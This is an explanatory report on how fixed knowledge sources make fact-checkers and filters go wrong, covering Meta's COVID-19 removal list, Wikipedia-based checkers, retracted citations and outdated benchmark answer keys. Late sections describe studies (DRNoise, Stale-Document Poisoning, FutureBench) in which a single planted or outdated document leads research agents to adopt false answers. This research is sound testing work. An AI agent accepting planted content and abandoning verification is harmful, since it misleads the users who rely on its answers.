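The origin of the virus is still unresolved, though most of the published scientific evidence favours an animal origin. The WHO's advisory group of 27 experts concluded in June 2025 that the weight of the evidence suggests the virus passed to people from bats, directly or through another animal. The group still called the origin inconclusive because China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold at markets in Wuhan, or information on work and safety at the city's laboratories. In *COVID's origins*, 23 of the group's original members repeat that most of the peer-reviewed evidence points to animals.

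Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes the main studies. Two papers from 2022 found that the earliest known cases clustered around a market in Wuhan, and a 2024 paper found that susceptible wild animals and the virus had been in the same part of that market. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market, which supporters of the lab-leak theory treat as evidence against an animal origin.

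American officials, by contrast, have moved toward the lab-leak explanation. In January 2025 the CIA said, with "low confidence" and without new evidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely (Spectrum News 13, 2025). The White House has published a web page that presents a lab leak as the true origin. In June 2026 the Director of National Intelligence released documents under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. One newly declassified record, a 2020 intelligence assessment, found that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had the capabilities and research activities that a laboratory origin would require. It did not conclude that anyone had engineered the virus or that it had leaked, as even U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns on the issue, acknowledges.

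A verifier with a current knowledge base should therefore mark the claim that COVID-19 was man-made as undecided. Blocking it as false or storing it as a fact because Facebook lifted its ban would overstate the evidence.

### How doubt disappeared along the way

In both cases, somebody recorded a provisional judgement as a fact. Studies on airborne spread were inconclusive in March 2020, which was a reason to call the matter undecided. But the WHO called it a fact that the virus was not airborne, Rappler rated the claim of airborne spread false, and Facebook's software could use only that rating when it looked for copies. ChatGPT likewise went from missing evidence to a denial when it said Maduro had not been captured.

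The Oversight Board's 2023 opinion, *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation*, shows how this could also happen to the removal list. Meta usually picked a claim and asked a health authority whether it was false and might cause harm. When Meta asked whether COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks, the authority replied that there was "no evidence" of this, but mentioned reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in adolescent boys and young men. A list of banned claims would leave out the part about myocarditis, and a moderator could easily remove a post that used "heart attack" loosely for a real side effect.

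The knowledge base also depended, in practice, on one authority, the WHO. Rappler's article cites the WHO, the Philippine health department and CNBC. But CNBC took its account of how the virus spreads from the WHO, and the health department, citing preliminary studies, accepted airborne spread only in hospitals. Counting the sources would have overstated the independent support. Someone whose post Rappler had rated could appeal only by emailing Rappler, which would presumably have consulted the WHO again. The Board later recommended that a different fact-checker hear such appeals. Meta refused, saying fact-checkers had too little time to review each other's work.

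The system set no dates for reviewing claims. Rappler dated its evidence "As of April 13", but its rating had no expiry date. The rule against claims that the virus was man-made lasted only 107 days because the subject was front-page news. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had changed its position on at least one other listed claim, about the death rate from COVID-19. In 2022 it said it had no information that any of the remaining claims had stopped being false or harmful, but it had not asked the health authorities again.

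### For and against filtering by official consensus

The best argument for the filters comes from early 2020, when experts put the death rate at about 2%, there was no treatment, and the WHO's website had a single page on the disease. People were recommending bleach as a cure. A company that waited for settled science would have left such advice up for months. Fact-checkers could not have kept up, because they never reached most of the posts in their queue.

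Most of the claims on the list were also plainly false, such as that 5G masts spread the disease, that masks contain worms, and that hospitals kill patients to sell their organs. The rules allowed jokes, personal experiences, political opinions and questions, so a post asking whether the virus might be airborne or man-made should have stayed up. Experts told the Board that misinformation on Facebook fell substantially after the removals began, but complained that Meta had not released the data needed to judge how well its measures worked.

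Critics doubted that anyone could apply such rules accurately to millions of posts. The American Civil Liberties Union warned that moderators would confuse opinion and experience with statements of fact. Simon Wood, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, argued that fact-checkers lacked the technical knowledge to assess complex papers. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, wrote in January 2022 that removing false content "may undermine the scientific process and public trust". Some governments also used misinformation as a pretext to silence critics and control discussion of the virus's origin.

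Filtering by consensus does further harm when the consensus is wrong. Greenhalgh and colleagues, in *How Covid-19 spreads*, argue that inaccurate accounts of transmission shaped a flawed policy response "with tragic consequences". Facebook's labels can have contributed only a little to that response, since governments took their advice directly from the WHO. But the labels hid a warning that could have led people to open windows.

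The two sides are partly talking about different claims. Let $q$ be the probability that a claim is false, $H$ the harm it does if it is false and stays up, and $L$ the loss if it is true and the filter blocks it. Blocking is then worthwhile when

$$qH > (1-q)L, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad q > \frac{L}{L+H}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bleach cure has $q = 0.999$ and that $H$ and $L$ are both 100. The expected harm from leaving it up is 99.9 and the expected loss from blocking it is 0.1, so the filter should block it. For airborne spread in April 2020, suppose $q = 0.7$. A false warning would have done modest harm ($H = 10$), mostly by using up masks that hospitals needed. Blocking a true warning would have exposed people to infection ($L = 50$). The expected harm is 7 and the expected loss is 15, so the filter should leave the post up. It should block the post only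 if the authority is at least 83% sure the claim is false.

Meta's three conditions covered $H$ and treated $q$ as either 0 or 1, but left out $L$. Stakeholders who told the Board that any mistakes should be "on the side of saving lives" assumed that this meant removing more content, but it means removing less when the content is a true warning about a danger.

### What the Oversight Board advised and what Meta did

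The Board published its opinion in April 2023. It accepted that Meta should keep removing false and dangerous claims while the WHO's declaration of a global emergency remained in force. It also advised Meta to reassess each of the 80 claims regularly, for example every three or six months, and to hear from scientists who disagreed with the consensus. The Board recommended that Meta publish the reasons for each decision and log any changes to the list. Tech Policy Press pointed out that the advice was not binding.

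The WHO ended the emergency on 5 May, about two weeks later. In June, Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation* that it would not review the individual claims, because the Board's advice had assumed a continuing emergency. It stopped applying the list worldwide, and in countries that still had an emergency, it would remove listed claims only when someone brought a post to its attention. It also promised an archive of the claims it no longer enforced, which was part of what the Board wanted from a change log.

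Meta fully accepted one recommendation about judgments going out of date, agreeing to explain that "false" means false on the best evidence available when it last re-evaluated the policy. That explanation is accurate, but it helps readers only if Meta also gives the date of that re-evaluation.

The whole list lapsed when the emergency ended, because one of the three conditions for removal no longer held. This was a crude way to retire the rules, since those against absurd claims lapsed on the same day as any that had become doubtful, although Meta kept a separate rule against dangerous miracle cures. If the WHO had extended the emergency by two years, a mistaken entry could have stayed on the list that much longer.

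### Why nobody knows the false block rate

Meta removed 27 million pieces of content as COVID-19 misinformation between March 2020 and July 2022, and restored 1.3 million of them (4.8%) on appeal. The share restored is not necessarily the share that were false blocks.

That figure could be far too high or too low, because Meta reviewed appeals only when it had the capacity, and many people probably never appealed. Restored posts were also not necessarily true. Jokes and personal stories were exempt whatever they claimed, and in January 2021 the Board made Facebook restore a French post that called a combination of hydroxychloroquine and an antibiotic a cure for COVID-19. The Board ruled this way because Facebook had not shown a risk of imminent harm, and it did not find that the treatment worked.

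Reviewers judged appeals by comparing the post with the list. In March 2021, an appeal against the removal of a post saying the virus was man-made should have failed, because the list still banned that claim. Reviewers can use appeals to correct posts that moderators matched to the wrong entry, but not to correct the entries themselves.

The term "false block rate" can also mean two things:

$$\frac{\text{true posts blocked}}{\text{all posts blocked}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\text{true posts blocked}}{\text{all true posts}}$$

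For the closed-world filter in the example with 1,000 claims, the first is 70 out of 270, or 26%, and the second is 70 out of 770, or 9%.

To estimate the share of blocked posts that were true, researchers would need a random sample of them, with the text, the date and the rule that Meta applied. They would split each post into claims, as with the graphic, and judge each claim true, false or undecided on today's evidence. A few thousand posts would be enough. If 1% of the blocked posts were true, an estimate from a sample of 2,000 would be within about 0.4 percentage points of that figure 95% of the time. To estimate the share of true posts that Meta blocked, researchers would also need a sample of the posts it left up.

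No such sample seems to be public, nor do counts of removals for each of the 80 claims. Facebook had displayed 195 million warnings by mid-2022 on posts its fact-checkers had rated, but that total is separate from removals, and Meta has not said how many of those ratings a fact-checker later changed. The Board asked Meta to work out which claims had led to too many removals and to publish its findings, as part of a review that Meta declined to carry out.

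## Fact-checkers that rely on a saved copy of Wikipedia

Rappler's journalists rated the COVID-19 graphic by reading what health authorities had published. Software can do a similar job, and the researchers who develop it often use a saved copy of Wikipedia as the knowledge base. Such a copy is free and covers most subjects, and because it never changes, two teams can test their software on the same material. But it lacks any corrections that volunteers make to the live encyclopedia after the copy is saved.

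### How the software reaches a verdict

Much of this work builds on *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a set of 185,445 short claims for training and testing automatic fact-checkers. Its knowledge base is the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages as they stood in June 2017. Workers wrote claims from sentences on about 50,000 popular pages, then altered many of them, for example by negating them or swapping names. In a separate round, workers looked for evidence in the same copy and labeled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

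Thorne and colleagues also built a simple checker. It finds the pages whose wording is most similar to a claim, giving rare words more weight, and picks the most similar sentences from those pages. A trained model then decides whether the sentences support the claim, refute it or do neither. One of the claims is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. To support it, the checker needs one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's population rank.

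This first checker chose the right label for 51% of test claims, compared with 33% for guessing. It chose the right label and found the right evidence for 32%. Later models did far better, at least when researchers gave them the right sentence.

Thorne and colleagues told their workers to label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough information", even though Wikipedia described her as a Colombian singer, because a person can have two citizenships. To refute the claim, the workers would have needed more explicit evidence, such as a sentence saying that Canada had denied her citizenship.

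### Counting every unsupported claim as an error

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) scores longer texts, such as a biography from a chatbot. A language model splits the text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. For each of these, the software retrieves five passages from the person's page in a copy of Wikipedia dated 1 April 2023, and a language model decides whether they support it. The score for a text $y$ with atomic facts $A_y$ and knowledge base $C$ is the supported share:

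$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

The automatic checker has only two verdicts, and "not-supported" covers both facts that Wikipedia contradicts and facts it doesn't mention. The score therefore follows the closed-world rule, which treats anything missing from the source as false.

Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from Perplexity AI, a chatbot that searches the web. A sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. Another seven counted as unsupported because a page omitted something it should have mentioned if the fact were true. For example, the chatbot credited the actress Julia Faye with a part in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but neither her page nor the film's mentioned the other. Treating an omission as evidence against a fact is reasonable when the page lists someone's whole career, but not when the page is out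 of date.

They also took 30 unsupported facts that ChatGPT had produced about little-known people and searched the whole web for them. Three were true, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Google Books listed but Wikipedia did not mention. Because the sample was so small, the real share of unsupported facts that are true could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. That share also measures how incomplete Wikipedia was in 2023, and it would presumably grow as the saved copy aged.

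The scoring rule also rewards a chatbot for leaving out recent events. Suppose a biography contains 40 atomic facts and the copy supports 30 of them. Three of the other ten are true but describe events after April 2023. The score is 30/40, or 75%. Without the three recent facts, it would be 30/37, or 81%. A model with an older knowledge cutoff could therefore score higher than an otherwise identical model with a later cutoff.

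Min and colleagues report that their best automatic checkers came within 2 percentage points of human checkers' scores. But the human checkers also used Wikipedia, at about the time the copy was saved, so the comparison can't show how the automatic checkers perform as the copy ages. Errors can also cancel out in the average, since wrongly accepting one fact and wrongly rejecting another leaves the score unchanged.

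The design is still used in *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version that computes the score in the same way and keeps the original assumption that pieces of information in the knowledge base do not conflict. Min and colleagues had already found exceptions in 2023. For example, Wikipedia's page on the Australian politician Tim Fischer gave both 2008 and 2009 as the year he became ambassador to the Holy See.

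### Retracted papers on Wikipedia

A checker also keeps any errors Wikipedia contained when the copy was saved. Errors from retracted papers are the easiest to trace, because retractions and Wikipedia edits are both dated. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) found 1,181 citations to 833 retracted papers on 900 pages of the English edition, and went through the pages' 824,079 revisions to see when each citation appeared and what happened to it.

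| When an editor added the citation | Citations | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the retraction | 608 | 51.5% |
| After the retraction, without a warning in the text | 237 | 20.1% |
| After the retraction, with a warning in the text | 336 | 28.4% |

The team called the 845 citations in the top two rows problematic. By October 2024, editors had removed 464 of them and added a warning in the text beside 103. The remaining 278, about a third, were uncorrected. The median time to correction was 1,344 days, or 3.68 years.

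Some Wikipedia editors cite retracted papers without a warning, even though the publisher's site may mark them "RETRACTED". Shi and colleagues suspect that some editors work from PDFs saved before the retraction, and that others copy references from other publications without opening the papers.

For the 3.68-year figure, a citation counted as corrected only when an editor removed it or put a visible warning in the article's main text. Warnings in the reference list did not count, because many readers never look there. The delay would be shorter if they did, since a program called RetractionBot adds them.

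For an automatic checker, though, the narrow definition is about right. FEVER uses only the introductions of pages, so it leaves out any note in the reference list. FActScore cuts each page into passages of up to 256 tokens (word fragments), so it may retrieve a claim without a warning that appears elsewhere in the text.

The definition is also too generous, because Shi and colleagues tracked citations rather than the sentences they supported. If an editor deleted a reference but kept the sentence, it would have counted as a correction. A checker would still accept the claim, which would no longer have a source attached.

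### How the team estimated the delay

A third of the citations had not yet been corrected, so averaging the correction times of the rest would have made editors look faster than they are. The team instead used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for studies in which some patients are still alive at the end.

The clock for each citation starts once the paper is both retracted and on the page. It stops at the correction or, failing that, on 24 October 2024, when the data end. The team excluded 83 citations that editors had dealt with before the retraction, which left 762. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share still uncorrected at time $t$ is

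$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the number of citations corrected at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ is the number still uncorrected and under observation just before. An invented example with six citations shows the effect:

| Years on the clock | Still under observation | Event | Estimated share uncorrected |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 6 | correction | 83% |
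| 2 | 5 | correction | 67% |
| 3 | 4 | data end | 67% |
| 5 | 3 | correction | 44% |
| 6 | 2 | data end | 44% |
| 8 | 1 | data end | 44% |

The estimate first falls below half at five years, so the median is five years. The median for the three corrected citations alone is two years.

The median delay was 228 days in the physical sciences, 724 in the social sciences, 1,846 in the health sciences and 2,720 (more than seven years) in the life sciences. The health figure is surprising because an organised group of editors maintains Wikipedia's medical pages. Shi and colleagues suggest there are too many old references for people to recheck by hand.

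### RetractionBot and highly cited papers

RetractionBot works from a list of retracted papers. According to Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/RetractionBot*, it searches articles for each paper's DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign. It adds a retraction notice to any reference that contains the DOI and doesn't already have a notice. It found 169 references to tag on its first run, but it misses citations that don't include a DOI.

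To see what went with faster correction, Shi and colleagues fitted a Cox model, which estimates the rate of correction at each moment among the citations that are still uncorrected. In simplified form,

$$h_i(t) = h_0(t)\,\exp\bigl(\beta_1 B_i(t) + \beta_2 C_i + \dots\bigr)$$

Here $h_0(t)$ is the baseline rate, which the team let differ between fields. $B_i(t)$ is 0 until the bot flags citation $i$ and 1 afterwards, and $C_i$ is the paper's academic citation count on a standardised logarithmic scale. The hazard ratio $e^{\beta}$ is the factor by which a feature multiplies the rate.

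| Feature | Hazard ratio |
|---|---:|
| RetractionBot has flagged the citation | 2.34 |
| The paper is free to read | 1.68 |
| The Wikipedia text called the paper disputed from the start | 1.63 |
| More tweets about the paper | 1.62 |
| More categories on the Wikipedia page | 1.27 |
| More academic citations | 0.85 |

For the three counts, the ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation. The association with tweets weakened over time.

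Editors therefore corrected flagged citations at 2.34 times the rate of otherwise similar unflagged ones. The switch from 0 to 1 matters because the bot can flag only citations that last long enough for it to find. If an editor removes a citation within a week, the bot may never reach it. A plain comparison of flagged and unflagged citations would count these quick removals as corrections of unflagged citations, which would make the bot seem to have no effect or even to slow correction.

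The ratio still doesn't prove that the flags caused the corrections, because a retraction that attracts attention could bring both the bot and the editors to the page. But a flag plausibly helps, since it identifies the bad reference, and the number of people who had edited a page made no detectable difference. The bot flagged about 59% of the citations while they were uncorrected, so it could have flagged more.

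Highly cited papers, by contrast, were corrected more slowly, at a rate about 15% lower for each standard deviation increase in citations. Shi and colleagues propose an "authority shield", meaning that editors hesitate to challenge a paper that so many scientists have cited. Editors may also leave the reference in place because a well-known paper can support a whole paragraph, which they would have to rewrite if they deleted it. The study used revision histories and did not ask editors for their reasons, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. The retracted findings that last longest on Wikipedia tend to be the ones that other publications repeat most, so a checker that looks for agreement elsewhere would find plenty of it.

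### How common the problem is

Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* quotes Laura Kurek, a University of Michigan researcher who studies Wikipedia and takes a more relaxed view. She said retracted papers are less than 0.1% of the 1.6 million scientific papers cited there and that "Wikipedia eventually gets it right", though she considered the delay substantial. Haohan Shi, who led the study, replied that the low rate, 0.034%, only reflects how rare retractions are.

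Both figures are right, and which one matters depends on the checker's job. A checker for general trivia will hardly ever be given a claim that rests on a retracted paper, but a medical checker will be given more of them. Shi and colleagues found that Wikipedia cited 2.2% of retracted health sciences papers but only 0.64% of those not retracted. One possible reason is that striking results attract both Wikipedia editors and the critics who get papers retracted.

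Some checkers use Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia that stores facts as database records. *Retracted articles in Wikidata* (2025), a blog post by a curator of biological databases, counted 499 statements supported by retracted articles. That is a tiny number for a database of Wikidata's size, and some of the statements may also have sound references. The curator's rule is that a database should not contain knowledge based only on a retracted article. Wikidata can apply this rule because it stores sources with each statement, but a checker that has only Wikipedia's prose cannot.

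Wikidata also passes retractions on to Wikipedia. When an editor cites a paper with the Cite Q template, the reference takes its details from Wikidata and displays a warning if the paper is marked there as retracted. In a later post, *Retracted articles cited in Wikipedia* (2025), the same curator noted that Wikidata had records for only about 22,000 of the more than 60,000 articles in the Retraction Watch database. A search of English Wikipedia found citations to dozens of the missing articles. One of them, a review, was cited on nine pages, including those on autism, casein and the gluten-free diet.

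That list needs to be read with care. It includes pages about scientific scandals, where citing a retracted paper is appropriate. At least one of the identifiers is incomplete, so it could match papers that were never retracted.

### Two claims about one physicist

In March 2023, *Nature* published a paper in which the physicist Ranga Dias and his colleagues reported that a material made of lutetium, hydrogen and nitrogen was a superconductor at room temperature, meaning that it carried electricity without resistance. The journal retracted the paper that November. Dias was then an assistant professor at the University of Rochester, but by November 2024 he no longer worked there.

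Suppose a checker uses a copy of Wikipedia from 1 April 2023, whose page on Dias says he works at the University of Rochester and states the paper's result as a finding, where a careful editor would have written only that the team had reported it. Today a chatbot writes, "Dias, who no longer works at the University of Rochester, created a room-temperature superconductor from lutetium hydride."

The checker splits the sentence into a claim about the job and a claim about the superconductor, then retrieves passages from the page for each. The passage on the superconductor supports that claim, so the checker passes it, although the only evidence for it has been withdrawn. The passage on his career lists him as on the Rochester staff, so the checker rejects the claim about his job, which is true.

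A better chatbot might add that *Nature* had retracted the paper. The copy contains nothing about that, because it hadn't happened yet.

| Claim | Copy of April 2023 | Verdict with three labels | Verdict with two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dias created a room-temperature superconductor | supports | supported (**false pass**) | supported (**false pass**) |
| Dias no longer works at Rochester | contradicts | refuted (**false block**) | not supported (**false block**) |
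| *Nature* retracted the paper | has nothing | not enough information | not supported (**false block**) |

With two labels, the checker accepts the retracted result and rejects the news of its retraction. If a developer used these verdicts to edit the chatbot's answer, the edits would make it worse. The third label prevents only the mistaken rejection, and only if the filter doesn't also block undecided claims.

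### Training a checker on Wikipedia's revisions

Giving the checker a newer copy of Wikipedia works only if the checker uses it, and a language model may instead rely on what it learned in training. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, tested this by giving models two nearly identical passages, one that supported a claim and one that did not. A model trained on FEVER got 95% of ordinary FEVER claims right, but when the researchers swapped one passage for the other, it changed its verdict only 56% of the time.

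The researchers collected Wikipedia edits to teach models to notice such changes. Workers examined 304,671 revised sentences and found that 107,056 of the edits changed a fact, such as the number of coronavirus cases in a country. Other workers then wrote claims that were true under one version and false under the other. After training on these claims and on FEVER, the model changed its verdict 86% of the time and did almost as well as before on ordinary claims.

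This training improves only the checker's last step. Schuster and colleagues gave the model the right passage each time, so the result does not show that a checker would find the passage or that the passage would be up to date. In the Dias example, a model trained this way would follow the April 2023 copy more closely and make the same errors.

Revisions can also be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, an editor replaced the statement that spayed animals tend to gain weight with one calling this a superstition. Vets do warn owners about weight gain after spaying, so the old sentence may well have been better.

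Even newer models tend to miss an error in a minor part of a claim, as Liu and colleagues found in 2026.

### Searching the live web

A checker that searches the web has no saved copy to go out of date. It could find the retraction notice for the lutetium paper and a recent account of where Dias works. It would also have found Wardere's memoir. In 2023, Min and colleagues scored biographies written by chatbots, giving Perplexity AI, which uses search, 71.5% and ChatGPT without search 58.3%. The chatbot with search clearly wrote better biographies, but this doesn't show that a checker with search gives better verdicts.

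Searching brings a new danger because it can return any published page, including outdated or false ones. *DRNoise* (2026) measured how a single bad page affects AI agents that do research by searching. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent can work out the answer from ordinary records in two separate ways. One task asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent has to combine a list of vendors, certificate expiry dates and delivery records. *DRNoise* then added a short trade review that named the wrong supplier and ran the task again with everything else unchanged.

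| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

On tasks they had solved without the false document, these models gave the planted answer between 73% and 98% of the time. They often stopped searching sooner, and some had already retrieved records that disproved the answer. Telling them to verify their findings helped but did not fully restore their accuracy. GPT-5.4 did better in a different research program, but its accuracy still fell by 48 points.

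*DRNoise* includes a simple model of why stopping early is so costly. Suppose that an agent has seen a false answer and needs $m$ more steps to reach the record that refutes it. If it gives up and accepts the answer with probability $s$ before each step, the probability that it ends up with the false answer is

$$1 - (1-s)^m$$

If $s$ is 0.2, an agent one step from the refutation goes wrong 20% of the time, and an agent three steps away goes wrong 49% of the time. To check a claim in a treatment guideline that depends on a retracted trial, the agent might need three steps, from the guideline to a review, then to the trial, then to the trial's retraction notice. An agent that treats the guideline as sufficient doesn't take any of these steps.

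These results probably overstate the risk for ordinary questions. The researchers made sure that the false document stated its answer outright and that no truthful document did. On the real web, a plain statement of the truth is often just as easy to find, and a retraction notice is very direct. The agents also searched a closed collection rather than the live web, and newer models may be more careful. But an outdated page resembles the planted document in that it gives a direct, confident answer with no sign that it's wrong.

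Live search also lacks the main advantage of a fixed copy, which is that checks can be repeated on the same text. Someone who repeats a check a month later may get different pages and a different verdict, and can't tell whether the facts changed or only the search results. A checker could save the pages it used, with the date, so that others can at least see what the verdict was based on.

### Checking answers against a company's documents

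Companies that run chatbots often care more about their own manuals and policies than about the whole web, so commercial output filters compare a chatbot's answer with documents the customer supplies. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, for example, can score how well an answer is grounded in a source text and block it if the score is below a threshold the customer sets. The score measures agreement with the source, not whether the source is still valid. A stricter threshold would block more answers that are true but missing from the documents, and would still allow an answer that matches an expired policy word for word.

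Suppose a shop's document store contains a 2023 policy that gives customers 30 days to return a purchase and a 2026 policy that gives them 14. A closed-world filter can pass either answer, because each has a policy that supports it. FActScore's assumption that the knowledge base doesn't conflict with itself therefore matters more here than it does for biographies. If nobody has added the 2026 policy, the filter passes "30 days" and blocks "14 days", which is the correct answer.

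The closest evidence from 2026 comes from Shah and colleagues, who gave language models a damaged record of internet standards. The models gave more weight to the record than to the titles and dates, and they caught fewer outdated citations than they had without it.

*DRNoise* may also apply more to company documents than to the web, because its collection is a closed set of memos, ledgers, audits and staff rosters. The planted documents look like ordinary business reports, and an old summary that someone forgot to delete would look much the same. The agents in that test answered questions rather than filtering another model's answers, so the size of the effect could differ for a filter. A filter that retrieves only a few passages is even less likely than a searching agent to find the record that contradicts the summary.

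Unlike Wikipedia's readers, a company decides when its own policies change. It can remove the 2023 policy on the day the new one takes effect, provided somebody knows where every copy is stored.

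## Test answer keys that mark up-to-date answers wrong

The answer key for SelfAware, a 2023 test set, still lists China as the most populous country, so a language model that answers India loses a mark. The United Nations estimated that India overtook China in April 2023, so the key was probably out of date before SelfAware appeared. Jiang and colleagues point out that SelfAware's questions come from older test sets.

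An answer key is the simplest kind of fixed knowledge verifier. It stores one accepted answer per question, or sometimes a few, and applies the closed-world rule by marking every other answer wrong. Its false blocks are much easier to count than Facebook's, because anyone can ask a model the same questions and look up the current answers.

### Five answer keys checked in July 2025

Jiang and colleagues did this for five benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. They used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions, those whose factual answers can change. On 18 and 19 July 2025, their software searched Wikipedia and the wider web for the current answers. They also put the questions to eight models released in 2023 and 2024, and used a language model to judge whether two answers stated the same fact.

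For question $i$, let $y_i$ be the answer in the key, $y_i^*$ the current answer and $\hat y_i$ the model's answer. With $n$ time-sensitive questions, the two main measures are

$$\text{Dataset Drift Score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[y_i \neq y_i^*]$$

$$\text{Evaluation Misleading Rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i = y_i^* \,\wedge\, \hat y_i \neq y_i]$$

The Dataset Drift Score is the share of time-sensitive questions whose stored answer is no longer current. The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share of these questions on which the model gives the current answer but the key marks it wrong, so it counts false blocks. The population question raises the drift score whatever the model answers, but it raises the misleading rate only if the model answers "India".

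| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive share | Drift | Misleading rate, lowest to highest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.22% | 37.05% | 9.16–19.92% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.76% | 63.78% | 7.56–17.11% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.19% | 24.19% | 9.52–24.06% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.58% | 36.88% | 8.13–23.13% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.15% | 28.26% | 10.51–22.46% |

Researchers still rely on these tests. In 2024 alone, Natural Questions and TruthfulQA each received more than 1,000 citations.

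### Why better-informed models lost more marks

A model can lose a mark this way only if it gives the current answer. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer most often on all five benchmarks and had the highest misleading rate on four of them. This is only a tendency, since Llama 3.1 8B was about average on BoolQ's current facts but had the lowest misleading rate there.

An old answer key can also change which model ranks first. On TruthfulQA's 160 time-sensitive questions, Qwen2.5-14B gets 64 marks and GPT-4o-mini gets 57 under the old key. When their answers are marked against the retrieved facts, Qwen2.5-14B gets 65 and GPT-4o-mini gets 82.

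Some benchmarks also supply an outdated passage with the question. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions, each with a short text to read. Jiang and colleagues tested models on it with and without the texts, and compared how often each model's answers matched current facts with how often they matched the answer key. GPT-4o-mini's answers matched current facts more often by 4.44 percentage points without the text, but matched the key more often by 14.89 points with it. The same reversal occurred in all four models whose answers had matched current facts more often without the text.

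BoolQ began as a reading test, so a model is supposed to answer from the passage. This becomes a problem when someone reports the score as a measure of factual knowledge. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a question about whether people have to pay to use ITV Hub, a British streaming service. The keyed answer is yes, but the passage describes a paid upgrade that removes the adverts, so the key may have been wrong from the start.

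Newer models are vulnerable to outdated passages too. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave models genuine documents that later guidance, rulings or software releases had replaced. In a test of GPT-5.5, a single outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers the model had got right without it. The wording of the instructions also matters. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave o4-mini news-style passages that contained a planted false answer. When they told it to check the passage and then answer from it, it gave the planted answer on 87.0% of questions, up from 33.9%.

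### Drift scores that conflict with the other results

The misleading rate cannot exceed the drift if answers match exactly. If the model's answer equals the current one and differs from the key's, then the key's answer differs from the current one. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini's misleading rate is 24.06% and the drift is 24.19%, so the model would have to know the current answer to almost every question with an outdated key. The published percentages imply these counts for the 798 time-sensitive questions:

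| GPT-4o-mini's answer | Questions |
|---|---:|
| Matches both the key and the current answer | 103 |
| Matches only the current answer (**false block**) | 192 |
| Matches only the key (**false pass**) | 88 |
| Matches neither | 415 |

A drift of 24.19% is 193 questions. GPT-4o-mini would therefore have known the current answer to 192 of the 193 questions with outdated keys but to only 103 of the other 605 (17%), which is very hard to believe. The 88 false passes can also occur only when the key is outdated, so with exact matching the drift must be at least 280 questions, or 35%.

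Loose matching could explain part of the conflict, but probably not all of it. The language model judged each pair of answers separately, so it might match both a stored population of 1.40 billion and a model's answer of 1.46 billion to a current figure of 1.43 billion, yet call the first two different. To explain all of the conflict, that would have to happen on at least 87 questions, or 11%. The judge was 97% accurate in a human check, so with three comparisons per question, only about 9% of questions would contain any judging error.

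On BoolQ, by contrast, GPT-4o-mini's reported drift of 63.78% is far higher than the 30% to 39% its results imply. Each of the two doubtful drift scores also equals, to two decimal places, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy against current facts on the same benchmark. That could be a coincidence, but a copying error in the table seems more likely.

For TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SelfAware, the drift scores agree with the other results to within about a percentage point. A fair summary is that roughly a third of the time-sensitive answers no longer matched what the software found in 2025. The published range of 24% to 64% makes the benchmarks look more different than they probably are.

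Some of that third comes from search errors. Reviewers judged 89.52% of 105 sampled retrieved answers accurate, and a wrong retrieved answer makes a correct key look outdated. If such errors were spread evenly and never matched the key, a measured drift of 37% would correspond to a true drift of about 30%.

Other errors would make the drift look smaller than it is. The search software's instructions allowed it to accept facts that were "not the most recent", so some of the answers it gave as current may have been old. Judging by the first step's reported accuracy, about one in six of the questions it picked were not time-sensitive, so their answers would not have changed.

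### How much of a whole benchmark is affected

All these rates cover only time-sensitive questions, which are a minority of each test. A peer reviewer of the paper multiplied each test's time-sensitive share by its drift and found that outdated answers made up 0.82% of TriviaQA, 2.46% of Natural Questions, 3.15% of SelfAware, 7.22% of TruthfulQA and 8.77% of BoolQ. With the drift implied by GPT-4o-mini's results, the figure would be 4% to 5% for BoolQ and at least 3.6% for Natural Questions.

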